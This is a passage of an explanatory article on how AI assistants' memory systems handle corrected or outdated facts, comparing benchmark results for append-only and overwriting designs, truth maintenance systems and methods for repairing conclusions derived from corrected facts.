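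On LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions about long chat histories, the score rose from 67.8 to 94.4. The gains varied a lot by type of question:

| Type of question | Old design | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 94.3 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 46.4 | 98.2 | 51.8 |
| A user's preference | 76.7 | 96.7 | 20.0 |
| A fact that changed | 79.5 | 93.6 | 14.1 |
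| Dates and order of events | 51.1 | 97.0 | 45.9 |
| Facts from several sessions | 70.7 | 88.0 | 17.3 |

The improvement can't all be attributed to append-only writing, because Mem0 changed several other things at the same time. The new system stores what the assistant said, which the old one often ignored. It also links memories that mention the same person or place, and it combines three kinds of search, while the old system relied on fewer signals. Its keyword search now matches different forms of a verb, such as "attend" and "attending". Mem0 also lists a search that takes dates into account.

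The largest gain was on questions about what the assistant said, and it probably has little to do with overwriting. Questions about changed facts make up 78 of the 500, so they contributed only about 2 of the 26.6 points. Keeping old facts should help with questions about dates and order, since an agent can't say when something changed if it has deleted the earlier state, but so should a search that takes dates into account. The announcement compares only the two complete systems, so it doesn't separate these effects.

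The scores are also for Mem0's managed platform, which has features that the open-source version lacks. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new system scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions at a million tokens, its lowest result among ten categories. An add-only store would be expected to struggle with this, but Mem0 gives no BEAM score for the old design to compare.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared an open-source release of Mem0 that chooses among memory operations with a later release that only adds memories. A model answered questions about 150 changed facts using what each release retrieved. When every statement gave the full name of a person or organisation, the older release scored 72.0% and the add-only release 62.7%. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the older release scored 50.0% and the add-only release 58.0%. These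 results don't show that either writing rule is clearly better, and the releases also differ in other ways.

### Finding the current fact and using it

StaleBench contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The correct answers come from Wikidata. Murshed used 468 of these facts for the main results and the rest for tuning.

A question about Sagan's current team matches the old and new statements about equally well, because both contain his name. In a store that kept everything and searched by similarity, the top result was out of date for 53.0% of questions. Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of questions with a current top result from 46.4% to 92.5%, but the answers got worse. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model that read the top five results, answered 55.8% of questions correctly before the sorting and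 32.9% after it.

To find out why, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top result for each of the 468 questions, nearly always the current fact. One memory kept old versions of facts, which filled some of the other four results. The other replaced old versions with new ones. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the memory that replaced old versions and 32.7% with the one that kept them. GLM-4.6, another open-weight model, scored 97.9% and 68.4%. Since both memories returned the same top result, the lower scores came almost entirely from the models failing to use the current fact.

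The easiest remedy is to show the dates. When each statement in the prompt had its year beside it, Qwen scored 98.3% with or without the old versions in memory, and GLM scored 97.2% without them and 95.7% with them. An append-only log already has dates, so Mara's assistant could use this remedy immediately. But it works only if the dates are right and the newest statement is true.

A view of memory that contains only current facts solves this problem by keeping old versions out of the prompt, but only if the search is limited to that view. Zep's engine, Graphiti, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search still returned them. Putting the valid facts first raised the reader model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

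Models can answer incorrectly even when they are told which statement is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the prompt always included the newest statement.

They then took the 74 questions about facts with an older version and built prompts of four statements each. When the prompt contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models they tested answered every question correctly. When the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3 14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

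These numbers may overstate the problem for an assistant like Mara's. The "updates" in this test are deliberately false, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old values often match what the model learned in training. A model would have learned nothing in training about where Orlo ships from that could conflict with an update.

Agents that act through tools also fail at times to use the current value after retrieving it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 harder episodes in which the retrieved text contained the correct latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this.

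Retrieval can still fail, especially when people use different names for the same thing. To replace an old fact or mark it as outdated, the software has to recognise that the new statement is about the same fact. In StaleBench, a system that looked for exact names put a current statement first for 97.2% of questions when the statements used full names, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms. For a system that relied on overall similarity, the share fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Approximate name matching did much better, at 83.1%, when the software used it both to store statements and to interpret questions. If Mara sometimes calls her supplier "Orlo" and sometimes "the bearings people", her assistant probably needs something better still, because approximate spelling won't connect those two names.

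### When nobody says that the fact has changed

Mara told her assistant plainly that Orlo had moved, but people often mention a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and memory systems notice such changes. In one example, a user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later says that he has broken his leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes for a while.

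The researchers wrote 400 such pairs of messages with the help of language models, had experts check them, and placed them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each pair. The direct question is whether the old fact still holds. The loaded question is based on the old fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The practical question is a request for something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan, with no mention of either message.

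The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The three question columns average results from cases where the news is about the outdated fact itself and cases where it is about something that fact depends on, like the broken leg.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
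| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM, using GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini had the best score of any model without a separate memory system. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The gap between the direct and loaded questions is still worrying, because users often ask loaded questions. Mara might ask "Since Orlo is in Lyon, can we get the bearings by Friday?" because she has forgotten about the move.

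Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. On the direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but still failed in 56.1% of those. Out of 100 direct questions, it failed to retrieve the new evidence on about 22 and retrieved it but still failed on about 43. On the loaded questions, it failed 99.0% of the time even when it had the new evidence.

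Much of the problem started when LightMem stored the new message. The three entries it recalled included the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update. The old and new memories then both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built in response, keeps track of which memory entries are current. When a new session arrives, a model checks the entries that the session might affect and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. The answering model relies only on the active entries and treats stale ones as history. This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMEM scored much lower on the practical questions than on the others, and its designers had already seen where other systems fail on this test.

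Marking facts as stale on indirect evidence also has risks. In one STALE example, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in a desert. An assistant that overwrote the home city would lose a fact that may still be true. An assistant with a current view could instead mark the city as unknown and ask the user.

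### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

Overwriting keeps contradictions out of the prompt, but the model that does it can make mistakes.

In ERASE, a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes each of them. When Murshed tested it with GLM-4.6 making these decisions, the reader model answered 98.0% of 150 questions correctly, more than with any of the three commercial or open-source systems compared. But with the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, ERASE deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and the search returned no version of 13.3% of the facts.

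The damage can build up over many updates. Liu and Zhao found that repeated consolidation changed the dates and status of stored events. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewriting memories affects an agent's performance. The memories in that study were mostly general lessons that a model drew from earlier tasks, such as how to approach a type of puzzle.

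The clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without a memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it could solve only a little over half of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same solutions, so the decline came from updating the memory one puzzle at a time.

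Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do at each update:

| What the model could do when updating | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Store the raw attempts and write no lessons | 76.6 |

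Append-only writing alone helped a little, raising accuracy from 43.2% to 50.0%. Hiding the earlier lessons from the model added another 20 points, presumably because it could no longer build on its own mistakes. Deletion also helped, so a memory that only grows isn't ideal. Accuracy was highest with the raw attempts, which favours an agent that keeps its log and derives its lessons from it each time instead of editing its previous notes.

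More capable agents had a milder form of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memories and freely inspect, revise and delete entries. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still higher than its score without memory.

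These experiments give a strong reason to keep the raw record. But lessons about puzzles don't go out of date as a supplier's address does, so the experiments don't show that an agent reading the record would pick the current address. The StaleBench results suggest that it often wouldn't, unless the software added dates or removed the old versions.

### Memory of Memory

Qin and Lu built a system, P-Mem, that combines the complete record with a current view. It stores facts under keys such as "Orlo's location". When a new fact arrives, a language model chooses an operation that relates it to the current value, and the software never deletes the value it replaces. In Mara's case, the five main operations would work as follows:

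| Operation | New information | Current value afterwards | What the software does with the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Mara says that Orlo has moved from Lyon to Gdansk. | Gdansk | Marks Lyon as superseded |
| Reject | Mara says that Orlo was never in Lyon and ships from Porto. | Porto | Marks Lyon as contradicted |
| Contest | A second email gives a different address, and neither email is clearly more reliable. | The first address, flagged as contested | Keeps the second address as an alternative |
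| Resolve | Orlo confirms one of the two addresses. | The confirmed address | Marks the other as contradicted |
| Revoke | Mara says that the report of a move to Gdansk was a mistake. | Lyon again | Marks Gdansk as revoked |

A sixth operation leaves the value alone but records further support for it, for instance when the carrier confirms what Mara said.

Accept and reject correspond to the distinction in belief revision theory between a change in the world and a mistake in the record. Contest is useful because it lets the assistant admit that it doesn't know which address is right. Revoke works well for false reports, but it could go wrong if Orlo closed its Gdansk warehouse and nobody knew the new address, because revoking Gdansk would bring back Lyon, which Orlo had already left.

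Qin and Lu ran their main comparisons with a small model, Qwen3 4B. In one test, a household object moved up to eight times while four other objects also moved, and the model had to give the first object's current location. Each row of the table shows the percentage of correct answers across 140 cases.

| Moves | Current view | Ten closest messages | Ten closest messages, numbered by arrival | The object's own messages, in order |
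|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 98.6 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 64.3 | 94.3 |

The search nearly always found the right messages, so the drop to 25.0% came from failing to work out their order. Sorting the object's own messages by time nearly solved the problem, but the software first had to know which messages those were. The current view avoided the problem because it processed each message as it arrived.

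Another test added a false update and later a message that withdrew it without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the original location in every case, but never did so when its old values were deleted. The failure was nearly guaranteed, since no system can restore the only copy of something it has deleted. The ordinary store of messages recovered the location in 92.0% to 97.9% of cases. Graphiti kept the old location but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a closed fact.

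The test is less useful for comparison with Mem0. An earlier release of Mem0, which could still update and delete memories, adopted the false update in only 8.6% of cases, so it rarely had a false update to undo.

The current view had a clearer advantage when two reports conflicted and a later check resolved the conflict. P-Mem flagged every conflict and gave the right answer after the check in 97.9% of cases. A model that read the stored messages noticed 96.4% of the conflicts but gave the right answer after the check in only 57.1% of cases.

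P-Mem did less well on ordinary conversation. On the 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, it gave the outdated answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% for MemoryOS, which keeps everything and decides which fact to use at reading time. But P-Mem got this result by also deciding at reading time. It retrieved the original messages, compared them in pairs, and dropped the earlier one whenever two gave different values for the same thing.

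When P-Mem answered these questions from the current view it had built while reading the conversations, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 52.6%, and it gave outdated answers to 33.3% of the questions where that was possible. The small model had missed changes that users mentioned in passing. A 35-billion-parameter model caught more of them, raising accuracy to 61.5% and lowering outdated answers to 20.4%. The software also tended to file the same fact under several names, and the larger model didn't fix that.

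Dropping earlier messages can also remove facts that are still true. If a user mentions one film in May and another in June, the June message may look like an update, but the agent needs both messages to count the films she has seen. When the software applied this method to all 500 questions, accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 29.3% to 15.2%.

For single facts, an ordered log may be enough. On the numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues also used, P-Mem answered 95% of simple questions correctly in the shortest history, and a plain store with arrival numbers answered 94%. P-Mem's current view helped more with questions that required a chain of facts, where P-Mem scored 41% and the plain store 14%. With a plain store, the model has to pick the current version again at every step, so its errors add up. In the longest history, the scores fell to 11% and 8%,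 a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions.

### When support is withdrawn and nothing replaces it

In most of these tests, a new value replaces the old one. Sometimes, though, Mara withdraws a statement without replacing it, and the assistant has to check whether its conclusion still follows from the remaining evidence.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task. In the simplest version, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, now because B has the highest score.

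All ten models got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right in only 46.7% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 93.1% of the cases where it should have changed. They failed to use evidence that was already in the conversation and was enough to answer correctly. Some seem to have treated the withdrawal as disqualifying the candidate, or in belief revision terms, to have confused giving up a belief with adopting its opposite.

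Mara's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it prefers Orlo because she said Orlo is the cheapest supplier, and it also knows that Orlo is the fastest. If she takes back the claim about price, the assistant may drop Orlo, even though speed is still a good reason to order there.

The models showed the same weakness on two tests of logical reasoning. On a third test, which involved tracking where things are, they did slightly worse when the answer should have changed. Asking for a short explanation before each answer raised accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Explicitly telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 points across the four tests.

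Training five of the models on examples from each test worked better. It raised their accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the test. But training on the candidate task raised their accuracy on the other three tests by only 2.0 to 6.0 points. The models may have learned to handle one kind of question rather than to reconsider evidence in general.

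In all these experiments, the withdrawn statement stayed in the conversation, and the model had to disregard it. A memory system with a current view could remove the statement from the prompt and ask the question again without it. The study didn't test this, but it would reduce the candidate task to comparing three scores.

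## What should happen to conclusions drawn from a corrected fact?

When Mara takes back her remark about Lyon, the two-day delivery estimate and the Wednesday rule lose their basis. Both stay in the current view unless the software has a record of where they came from.

### A record of reasons

In 1979 Jon Doyle published a design for a program, called a truth maintenance system, that determines which conclusions to keep believing after a fact is corrected. It runs alongside a problem solver, the part of the software that draws the conclusions. The problem solver reports a justification for each conclusion, and the truth maintenance system labels every statement IN (believed) or OUT (not believed). A justification can require some statements to be IN and others to be OUT. A statement is IN if at least one of its justifications has all its requirements met.

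For Mara's assistant, the justifications and labels would look like this:

| Statement | Must be IN | Must be OUT | Label in March | Label after Mara takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Mara said that Orlo ships from Lyon | nothing | nothing | IN | IN |
| b. Mara took the remark back | (no justification until she does) | | OUT | IN |
| c. Orlo ships from Lyon | a | b | IN | OUT |
| d. Parcels from Lyon take two days | nothing | nothing | IN | IN |
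| e. Orlo parts arrive in two days | c, d | nothing | IN | OUT |
| f. Mara likes her parts by Friday | nothing | nothing | IN | IN |
| g. Order from Orlo on Wednesdays | e, f | nothing | IN | OUT |

When b becomes IN, the system relabels c, then e, then g. It deletes nothing, and a stays IN because Mara did say it. The design therefore suits an append-only log, which holds the statements and justifications permanently, while the labels are part of the current view.

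Marking a statement OUT retracts it without declaring it false. If the assistant had also noted that Orlo's last ten parcels took two days, e would have a second justification and would stay IN, along with the Wednesday rule. Language models often get this case wrong when they have to work it out from the conversation. If Mara finds that she was right about Lyon after all, the old labels come back without the problem solver redrawing any conclusions.

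The system also does not allow circular support. If the assistant justified the two-day estimate by the Wednesday rule and the Wednesday rule by the estimate, the two could keep each other IN forever. Doyle therefore required every chain of reasons to start from something that does not depend on the rest of the chain.

The system can't evaluate a justification because it treats each statement as a symbol with no internal structure. It can't detect that "two days" doesn't follow from a carrier's table, or that Lyon and Gdansk are different places, unless the problem solver reports it. In an agent, the problem solver is a language model, and the reasons it cites are often inadequate.

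### Several contexts at once

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986) objected in *An Assumption-based TMS* that this makes it very hard to compare two equally plausible answers, and that there is no efficient way to return to an earlier state. He had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, derives predictions and looks for contradictions among them, so its database must hold contradictory predictions at the same time.

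His version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. He calls each set an environment. A statement $n$ holds in a context with assumptions $C$ exactly when the context includes one of those sets:

$$n \text{ holds in } C \quad\text{iff}\quad E \subseteq C \text{ for some } E \in \text{label}(n)$$

Suppose two emails disagree about Orlo's new address. The assistant makes three assumptions: the first email is right and Orlo is in Gdansk ($G$), the second is right and Orlo is in Prague ($P$), and the carrier's delivery times are correct ($C_t$). Parcels take five days from Gdansk and three from Prague.

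| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Orlo parts take five days | $\{G, C_t\}$ |
| Orlo parts take three days | $\{P, C_t\}$ |
| Wednesday is too late to order for Friday | $\{G, C_t\}$ or $\{P, C_t\}$ |

Orlo has only one address, so the system records $\{G, P\}$ as a "nogood", a combination that cannot hold. This does not affect anything that depends on only one of the two. The assistant can already stop ordering on Wednesdays, because that conclusion holds whichever email is right. Under Doyle's system, it would have had to pick an email first. When Mara confirms Gdansk, the software discards the sets containing $P$ and does not need to rework any conclusions.

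De Kleer warned that his system is not a panacea. It is built to find all solutions, so restricting it to one takes extra work. Because $n$ assumptions can form $2^n$ possible sets, an assistant with thousands of entries couldn't sensibly treat every entry as an assumption, but it could do so for the few that are in dispute.

### How many conclusions a correction makes wrong

Both systems treat a conclusion as suspect once the reasons for it no longer hold. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, built a test to measure how often such conclusions are actually wrong. In each of 50 simulated episodes, a supply-chain assistant received 24 source facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions under fixed rules, stored its answers, and used some of them to answer later questions. Twenty steps after each fact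 arrived, the software checked it and replaced it if it was wrong.

Correcting the facts was not enough when conclusions drawn from the old facts stayed in memory. On 462 questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 0.907 with an outdated conclusion in memory and 0.996 when the researchers removed it, or about 43 wrong answers compared with two. Accuracy was 0.991 when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same form, so the harm came from what the old conclusion said and not from the extra text. All the questions came from episodes that contained an outdated conclusion, so the average harm over all questions would be smaller.

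Chae and colleagues distinguish three groups of conclusions that a correction might affect. The first, the descendants by lineage, includes every conclusion that used the fact, directly or through other conclusions. The second, smaller group includes those whose correct answer changes with the correction. The third includes those that need repair because their stored answer is wrong after the correction.

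DeepSeek Flash, one of the two models that drew conclusions in the test, applied the rules without error, so the last two groups were identical. They made up 682 of the 2,630 cases in which a conclusion descended from a corrected fact. The conclusion was still right in roughly three quarters of the 2,630 cases.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the other model, occasionally stored a wrong answer, so the conclusions that needed repair were not always the ones whose correct answer had changed. In one episode, a project counted as ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two did, but Luna stored "no". A later correction raised the number to three. The correct answer was "yes" before and after the correction, so a system that repaired only conclusions whose correct answer had changed would have left the "no" in place.

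### Certificates

Suppose Mara can get bearings this week if either of two suppliers, Orlo or Brandt, has them in stock. The assistant believes both do, so it stores the conclusion that she can get them. It then learns that it was wrong about Orlo. The conclusion still holds, because Brandt's stock alone is enough.

Chae and colleagues call a set of inputs a certificate if its values force the stored answer whatever the other inputs are. For a rule $f$ with input values $x$, a set $S$ is a certificate when

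$$f(x_S,\, z) = f(x) \quad\text{for every possible } z$$

where $x_S$ are the values in $S$ and $z$ stands for any values of the rest. In the example, $\{A\}$ is a certificate and so is $\{B\}$. The table shows what happens when the software records different links and then corrects both facts, one after the other.

| Links recorded for the "yes" | After A turns out false | After B turns out false too |
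|---|---|---|
| From A and B | Works it out again: yes | Works it out again: no |
| From B only | Does nothing: yes, which is right | Works it out again: no |
| None | Does nothing: yes, which is right | Does nothing: yes, which is wrong |

The method in the second row takes less work than the first and is just as accurate, provided the software looks up the current values of both A and B when it recalculates the answer, even though it recorded a link from only one of them.

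The last row shows the result of a plausible method, which is to record an input only if changing it alone would have changed the answer. When both suppliers have stock, neither input passes that test, so the conclusion has no links and no correction ever reaches it.

How many inputs can be skipped depends on the rule. For "at least two of four", two true inputs are enough for a "yes". For "A and B", a "yes" requires both inputs to be true, but one false input is enough for a "no". The total of Mara's unpaid invoices requires every invoice.

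Chae and colleagues prove that certificates are enough, provided the rules and dependencies stay fixed. Stored conclusions always match the current facts, whatever the order of corrections, if the agent calculates each conclusion correctly, records links that include a certificate, and recomputes every conclusion a correction reaches from the current values of all its inputs. This works because a conclusion can't change while everything in its certificate stays the same.

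A language model chose such links well when the researchers asked it which memories materially supported each conclusion. In chains of reasoning five levels deep, its links led to only about half of the descendants by lineage, but to between 95% and 100% of the descendants that were wrong. The next table gives results for complete runs in which Luna drew the conclusions.

| Links recorded, or policy | Wrong conclusions reached (%) | Final wrong answers per episode | Conclusions worked out again per episode |
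|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100 | 0.02 | 10.8 |
| Smallest certificate | 98 | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| Inputs chosen by a model | 97 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Inputs that would change the answer alone | 83 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| Random, in the same numbers as the model's | 64 | 0.21 | 6.6 |
| No repair | – | 0.53 | 0 |
| Withdraw all descendants, rebuild none | – | 0.71 | 0 |

The random links matched the model's in number and in the share that were genuine but still missed about a third of the wrong conclusions, so it matters which half of the lineage the software records.

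Asking DeepSeek Flash to choose the links used about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair. For short rules like these, an agent would do better to record every input and accept the extra repair work later.

### Missing links and extra links

Chae and colleagues tested which link errors do the most damage by removing true links from a complete set or adding false ones. Removing a tenth of the true links cut the share of wrong conclusions that could be reached through the links from 100% to 85%. Removing a quarter cut it to 60% and raised final wrong answers from 0.04 to 0.43 per episode. Adding false links until they made up a third of the total did not reduce accuracy, but it raised the number of conclusions worked out again from 10.0 to 18.1.

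That is a strong argument for recording too many links rather than too few. The crudest method links each conclusion to everything in the prompt when the model wrote it. In this test, where each prompt contained four irrelevant entries, that method found every wrong conclusion but required 13.5 repairs per episode. Mara's assistant may have hundreds of entries in its prompt, in which case almost any correction would trigger a large recalculation.

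The assistant can also leave out fewer links than the supply-chain test suggests, because each step in its reasoning about Orlo, from the city to the delivery time to the order day, depends on the one before. On a public test made of such chains, where the agent looks up one fact in order to look up the next, 94% to 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed after an update. Sometimes the best way to keep a conclusion up to date is to work it out again each time instead of storing it. Storing the intermediate answers in the test didn't help much even when they stayed valid. When they became invalid, Luna's accuracy was 0.553 with the old answer in memory, compared with 0.921 if it had never stored one.

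Links from existing entries can't identify a conclusion that a new entry has made outdated. Suppose the assistant compares three price lists and stores "Orlo is the cheapest supplier". In July a fourth supplier sends a lower price. Nobody has corrected anything, and the new list has no link to the old conclusion because the list didn't exist when the assistant drew that conclusion.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, found that a memory system can often miss derived facts that need updating. They generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for each of a set of invented people, and had models derive facts about them. One system rechecked a fact only when something changed in the groups of records the model had cited for it. After ordinary revisions to the records, it missed 16.9% of the facts whose correct value had changed. After the person redefined a term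 such as "important contact", it missed 32.4%. It noticed every redefinition, and most of its misses involved records that became relevant later.

Another version rechecked an item whenever anything new arrived in the same source, such as the calendar. It missed at most 0.6% of the changes but also rechecked more than 99% of the unchanged items, so it was effectively refreshing the whole memory on a schedule.

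### Noticing a change and getting the new answer right

Finding the outdated conclusion is only half of the job. Xu and colleagues separate the two halves with a formula. Let $m$ be the share of changed items that the memory fails to notice, $r$ the share of repaired items that it gets right, and $a$ the share that are right among the items it didn't repair. Its accuracy on changed items is then

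$$(1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

After a redefinition, a memory that never detected changes ($m = 1$) was right on 7.5% of the changed items that depended on the person's definitions. A memory that detected nearly all of the changes and used the small model Qwen3.5-9B to derive each item again was right on 6.7%. Detecting the changes did not help because the model's repairs were mostly wrong. When ordinary code made the repairs instead, all of them were right.

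The difficult items required counting or comparing many records, such as finding "anyone with at least $n$ one-off meetings in the last $w$ days". None of the four open-weight models derived more than 25% of the changed items of this kind correctly. Most of the models had little trouble with facts that stand in a single record, such as somebody's employer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 94.4% of the counting items right and Opus 5.5 got 91.7% when their prompts contained every relevant record.

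A weaker model can improve by writing a program for each definition and letting the software run it. After revisions to the records, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the changed definition items by 57.4 percentage points. However, the programs sometimes returned values from records that no longer existed.

In Mara's case, a few lines of code can look up Orlo's city, find the carrier's delivery time and count back from Friday to get the order day. If the designer puts those lines into the function that computes the current view, the assistant doesn't need to store the delivery time or the order day. But many of an agent's conclusions are judgments that no such code could reproduce, and these need to be handled another way when the facts behind them change.

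### Mark, withdraw or rebuild

The mildest treatment is to leave the conclusion where it is and attach a warning. *PACMI* gives every entry one of four states and lowers its rank in searches about the present accordingly. A model first decides which entries the new evidence directly replaces. The software then follows the links onward, and the type of link determines the state. In Mara's case, after the move to Gdansk:

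| State | Rule | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No link from a replaced entry leads to it | Parcels from Lyon take two days |
| Needs verification | A changed entry supports it | Orlo parts arrive in two days |
| Historical only | It is a decision that used a changed entry | Order from Orlo on Wednesdays |
| Superseded | New evidence replaces it directly | Orlo ships from Lyon |

If several paths lead to one entry, that entry gets the state furthest down the table. In the paper's example, an agent learns that a hotel has sold out. Its memory that the hotel had rooms becomes superseded, the claim based on that memory needs verification, and the decision to recommend the hotel becomes historical. A similar memory about the hotel that doesn't depend on availability stays active, whereas a system that relied on similarity might have demoted it.

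The rule is quick to apply, but unlike Doyle's system, it doesn't account for other support a conclusion may have. It also demotes the Wednesday rule immediately, before the two-day estimate has been checked.

Across 100 cases with three questions each, the full system made 3 errors, and the best of the other systems made 29. Most of that advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Switching off propagation along links raised errors from 3 to 11, but that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.0574, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Each case had only six old memories, and the model saw up to five entries, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The effect might be clearer with a larger memory.

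The test favoured the system because the researchers supplied the dependency links by hand and the same two downstream entries really were affected in every case. It therefore couldn't show whether the rule demotes too much. The test again supported keeping the old text, since a system that rewrote memories in place got 58 of the 100 questions about the past wrong.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, take a stricter line. Their system first withdraws every descendant of the corrected entry, so that the agent can't use any of them. It then tries to build replacements from what remains valid, and puts a replacement into service only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired too. (Withdrawal takes text out of use, but erasing it from the log is another matter.)

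Some repairs aren't worth their cost. If conclusion $i$ has value $w_i$ and costs $c_i$ to rebuild, the system chooses $x_i = 1$ (rebuild) or $0$ (don't) to get the largest

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\, x_i \quad\text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The condition stops it from rebuilding the order day without the delivery time. A standard algorithm for finding the cheapest way to cut a network in two solves this exactly. In the experiments, the system recovered over 91% of what it could have recovered by attempting every repair, for 57% to 76% of the cost.

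Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. Zhao and colleagues' system left none, which follows from its design if the links are complete. This measure counts every descendant as a leak, even if it is still true, and most descendants in Chae and colleagues' test were still true.

The drawback of withdrawing every descendant is that most are not replaced. After corrections, the system replaced 45.1% of the repairable descendants in one set of tasks and 33.1% in the other. After deletions, it replaced 22.4% and 5.1%, and attempting every repair would hardly have done better, because many entries could only be computed from the deleted item. In Chae and colleagues' last table row, withdrawing all descendants and rebuilding none produced 0.71 wrong answers per episode, more than the 0.53 from leaving the outdated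 conclusions in place. Presumably some of the withdrawn conclusions were still right and were needed for later questions.

So suspecting too many conclusions does little harm if the agent can reliably work them out again, but a lot if it can't. The right response also depends on the stakes. If the assistant wrongly doubts its Wednesday rule, it makes one unnecessary lookup, and a warning mark is enough. If it wrongly trusts a conclusion about where to send Orlo's money, Mara may lose the payment. For payments, the assistant should withdraw everything that depends on the corrected entry and wait until it or Mara has rebuilt the conclusion.

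### When the agent has already acted

By the time Mara corrects the entry about Lyon, the assistant has ordered bearings based on the two-day estimate. The record of that order should not go OUT with the estimate. The estimate was the assistant's reason for ordering, but the evidence that it ordered is Orlo's confirmation, which the correction doesn't affect. The software can use links from beliefs to actions to find which actions to review, while the records of those actions remain true.

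*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the provenance graph from memories to plans, tool calls and answers. Given a failed task and the memories that caused the failure, the system follows the links forward from those memories and keeps any step with independent support. It deletes the faulty memories, sets some of the unsupported conclusions aside for auditors, and then reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

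On 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, the system produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time and used more model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases with the system, compared with 12.1% with the alternative.

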